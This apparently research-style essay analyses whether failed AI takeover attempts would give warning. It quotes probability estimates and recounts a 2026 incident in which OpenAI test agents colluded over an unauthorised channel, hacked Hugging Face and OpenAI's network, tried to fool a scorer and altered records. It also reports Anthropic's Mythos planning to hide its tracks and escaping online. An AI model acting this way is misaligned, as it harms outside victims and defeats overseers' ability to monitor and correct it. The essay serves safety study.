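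An employer could test for concealment by planting flaws and checking whether the AI reports them. An AI that hides a tenth of the flaws it finds has an 88 percent chance of hiding at least one of 20 planted flaws. If it hides one in a hundred, the chance is only 18 percent. An AI that can recognise planted flaws will report them all. A second model from another company could search the same code and might find flaws the first one left out. That works less well if the two models have the same blind spots, and it could fail completely if the second model shares the aims that made the first one dangerous.

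## What early hacking skill means for warnings before a catastrophe

An AI that hides flaws from its employer is dangerous partly because nobody finds out. People would be in a better position if another AI had already tried to seize power and failed. Such a failure is possible only after AIs become willing to try and before they can either win or tell that they would lose.

### How the dates interact

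The dates in this table are invented. In every row, AIs become willing to seize power in 2026.

| AIs can judge their chances | AIs can win | Failed attempts possible | Time left before AIs can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2034 | 5 years | 3 years |
| 2031 | 2029 | 3 years | None |
| 2027 | 2034 | 1 year | 7 years |
| 2027 | 2029 | 1 year | 2 years |

Suppose hacking skill makes an AI capable of takeover in 2029 instead of 2034. If AIs can't judge their own chances until 2031, the period for failed attempts ends in 2029 instead of 2031. Between those years, an AI could be able to win without knowing it, so it might succeed through recklessness or hold back from an attempt that would have worked.

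If self-assessment arrives in 2027, the period lasts one year in either case, but the time left to prepare afterwards falls from seven years to two. A government could pass a law, hire inspectors and correct its first mistakes in seven years, but in two it might only have time to pass the law.

A shorter period makes a warning less likely if attempts come at a steady rate. With an average of 0.3 failed attempts a year, the chance of at least one is

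1 − e^(−0.3 × years)

or about 78 percent over five years, 59 percent over three and 26 percent over one. But the rate may not stay the same. An AI needs accomplices to attempt a coup, whereas it can attempt a break-in with a terminal and an internet connection. If early hacking skill raised the rate to 0.5 a year, the chance over three years would be 78 percent again.

Hacking skill may also let AIs do harm sooner without letting them take over sooner. Past hackers seldom turned their access into lasting control. If AIs have the same difficulty, takeover competence still arrives in 2034, and people get several extra years in which AIs can cause alarming damage but can't take over. This is the best case for getting a warning, provided the AIs don't use their skill to erase the evidence.

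The number of independent AIs matters too, because a single overconfident AI is enough to produce a failed attempt. If 50 separately built models each had a 4 percent chance of badly overestimating their strength, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 percent. If all 50 were near-copies that shared the same judgement, as Hubinger expected, the chance would be 4 percent. However, an attempt by the most overconfident model might look so foolish that people would not see it as a warning about the others.

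### Whether software work teaches self-assessment

A model that repairs a calendar library gets test results within minutes. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance of passing for each of 20 repairs, but only 14 pass. If its estimates were accurate, 14 or fewer would pass about 1 percent of the time, so the model is almost certainly overconfident. A developer could reward accurate estimates directly. Even ordinary training, which rewards only passing repairs, provides some incentive to identify what hasn't been checked, because the model can then run another test before it finishes.

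An intruder gets much worse feedback than a programmer, since it can't tell whether silent defenders have noticed it. When they remove it, they don't explain which action gave it away. A developer could supply that information in a simulation, but not results from past AI takeovers, because there haven't been any. Software work should therefore teach a model more about judging computers than about judging the people watching them. Models in Irregular's tests didn't improve at avoiding detection, which is consistent with this.

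An AI may not need to judge its chances of success precisely, though. If it knows that it can't tell who is watching and that it would lose little by waiting, it has enough reason to wait. Poor self-assessment leads to failed attempts mainly in AIs that are overconfident or in a hurry.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another.

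Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to exchange messages. In less than a week the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

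OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and login details, and copied four private collections of code. After the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to a group of research computers.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to look for clues about how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task, so they had no need to steal the answers. But many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, because the flaw they had to use could not give them access. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating.

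OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent found the answer. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some of this behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and scoring code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, as reinforcement learning does whenever cheating scores well. The kind of training that gives models hacking skill early can therefore also make them prone to exceeding their instructions early.

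### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from its two accounts.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of unauthorised internet access | The leaders who responded in July did not grasp the significance of the messages |
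| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a software service that agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline, repaired some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity by agents | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

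Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first observation in May to understand what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

These agents were fairly conspicuous. They crashed a service that their own tests depended on and wrote openly to one another about cheating. An AI trying to avoid human attention would presumably have done neither. The delay suggests that a failed attempt to seize power might not serve as a warning even if it left plenty of evidence, because the evidence could reach several teams without anyone putting it together.

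### What the agents judged well and badly

The attack also offers some evidence about the agents' self-assessment, and they seem to have judged the software fairly well. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents became very confident that their task was impossible, and many of those agents were right.

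The agents were much worse at judging the scorer, partly because feedback was hard to get. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the agent could not use the result to correct its beliefs. The agents tried to get around this by persuading some agents to submit early and arranging for information about the scorer to reach the rest. Even so, Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

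The agents also misjudged what an examiner might read. At least a fifth showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained altered output, all of it apparently from small tests. But they showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, which the investigators then used to work out the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. The agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise it during training.

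This is one incident, and the agents weren't trying to estimate whether they could defeat humanity. But it fits the idea that software training teaches a model more about programs than about whoever checks its work. An AI with the same weakness might overestimate its chances against human opponents.

### Similar cases at Anthropic

Models from companies other than OpenAI have done this too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies.

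*The Hugging Face Incident*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes two other cases involving Anthropic's Mythos model. In one, Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output indicated that Mythos was planning how to cover its tracks. In the other, Mythos got onto the open internet and published details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

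The first case suggests that a model can know it is breaking a rule and try to hide it. By contrast, a model in the second case that was secretly preparing to seize power would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Early failures, or an exam taken too seriously

Some AI safety researchers have long expected lesser harms to appear well before any attempt at takeover. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable and independent than the last. If a tendency to pursue hidden aims also grows, it should grow gradually, and some model will act on it while the stakes are still small. People would see no warning only if a model had no aim except taking over the world and was willing to leave that to a later model. On this view, the cases of 2026 are the early failures that these more optimistic researchers predicted.

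Critics reply that the AIs people catch misbehaving may differ from the ones that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that AIs above a certain level of skill can reliably hide their aims, but only much stronger ones can take over. Researchers could then study hidden aims only in AIs below that level, and would have to hope that their remedies also worked on stronger ones. The problem is worse if the AIs share the same aims, because each can then wait for a more capable successor to take over.

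The other reading of the Hugging Face attack is that the agents were trying too hard to succeed on a test. Alexander argues that training models to complete long tasks gives them goals based on success at those tasks, and he considers the attack a textbook example. He wrote before the independent investigation and assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers, but his explanation works just as well if they were trying to fool the scorer. He also cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander puts the attack in the first group.

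Several findings support this reading. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a harmful change to some software and described it misleadingly. Most of the deception targeted an automatic scorer.

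However, an AI can seek power for the sake of a task. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, login details and information that might be useful to the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the main message board for at least four hours. More than 90 percent of them soon joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They did this to pass a test that would end within days. An agent with a task lasting years might have a reason to keep whatever power it gained.

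Overreaching to complete a task seems the better explanation for what the agents did. But the optimists were right that serious misbehaviour would come before AIs could take over. These claims are compatible because the attack is not evidence that a patient, power-seeking AI would also reveal itself early. Such an AI would behave well in the same test. Suppose that careless agents would cause an attack like this with 80 percent probability whether or not any model was secretly waiting for a chance to seize power. We would then learn nothing from the attack about whether such a model existed.

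In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander described the pessimists' argument that developers who correct faults as they appear will remove the ones that make an AI too stupid to hide its failures, but miss the ones that make it a successful sleeper agent. Because an obvious failure would achieve no plausible goal, the pessimists argue, people who wait for one before acting may never see one. Alexander was somewhat more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs to acquire coherent long-term aims gradually.

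The attack is also weak evidence about the models that companies sell, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. If he is right, the attack doesn't show that such training fails. He added that the training might not have prevented the attack, since released models often cheat too.

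### The forecasts of 2020

In the 2020 discussion where Kokotajlo made his argument about the three abilities, the commenter he was answering gave numerical forecasts of the warnings to expect.

| Severity | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with damage mostly to trust | An assistant falsely claims that it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
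| Major, with a lot of damage and huge news coverage | An AI blows up a building and hides its plans from all humans | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | – | 20% |

Each forecast assumes that AI progresses without a sudden jump, and that people have not solved the underlying problem by the time AIs capable of deliberately causing that much damage are doing a significant share of the world's work. The last forecast excludes attempts that other AIs defeat, because in those cases humans would already have lost meaningful control. The commenter described the 20 percent as mostly an admission of ignorance.

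The Hugging Face attack belongs in the moderate group, since a person who broke into a company this way could go to prison. It got as much news coverage as a major event but did far less damage than an explosion. None of the cases described here resembles a failed attempt to take over the world. This isn't evidence against the forecasts for the two most severe kinds of warning, because AIs able to do that much damage may not exist yet or may not yet do much of the world's work.

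One success is also weak support for a 90 percent forecast, because someone who had said 50 percent would have given the event a little more than half as much probability. The attack counts more heavily against anyone who expected no serious incident, but neither Kokotajlo nor Hubinger had said that. Kokotajlo expected various weaker warnings. By default, Hubinger expected no warning shot for deception in particular, and these agents mostly weren't trying to deceive people.

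The attack may not qualify as a warning shot by Hubinger's standard, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not deployed them, although the models harmed a real company. It qualifies under Carlsmith's broader definition, because the agents gained power that nobody meant them to have, and people noticed and stopped them. OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot".

### What changed afterwards

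Kokotajlo thought weaker warnings would make governments and AI companies only moderately more cautious, whereas the commenter expected a major increase in caution unless people were already very careful. The response to the Hugging Face attack is an early test of these predictions.

OpenAI locked away the main model's parameters and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It also announced stronger barriers between test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring agents' reasoning. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He said AI companies might have to slow development to give society time to prepare.

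More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, and OpenAI's official account appeared to endorse it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter made Kokotajlo noticeably more optimistic, apparently raising his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

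In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a revised bill that would require AI developers to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), report critical incidents and submit to audits. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their AIs quickly. Alexander thought it might be too soon to say that the attack prompted either bill. Obernolte and Trahan had been revising theirs for some time.

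These reactions go beyond a moderate increase in caution, but most are promises, proposals or requests. Development also continued, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Judging by what companies build, Kokotajlo's prediction therefore still looks reasonable, although their leaders' statements fit the commenter's prediction better.

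People outside the companies still depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI also chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove confidential information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say they left out nothing important as a result, but admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

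METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would be most useful when there is no outside victim. Hugging Face noticed a break-in and announced it, so some account of the attack would have become public whatever OpenAI did. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own network, the company could have kept the attack secret.

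Developers could also try to correct the behaviour by penalising models when their written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for not doing this, because the penalties might teach models to hide such plans instead of giving them up. A company would then detect fewer incidents and might conclude that the problem was going away.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". These agents wrote out their reasoning where people could read it, and mostly tried to deceive a scorer. If agents with the same skills had set out to deceive people, they might have left much less evidence.
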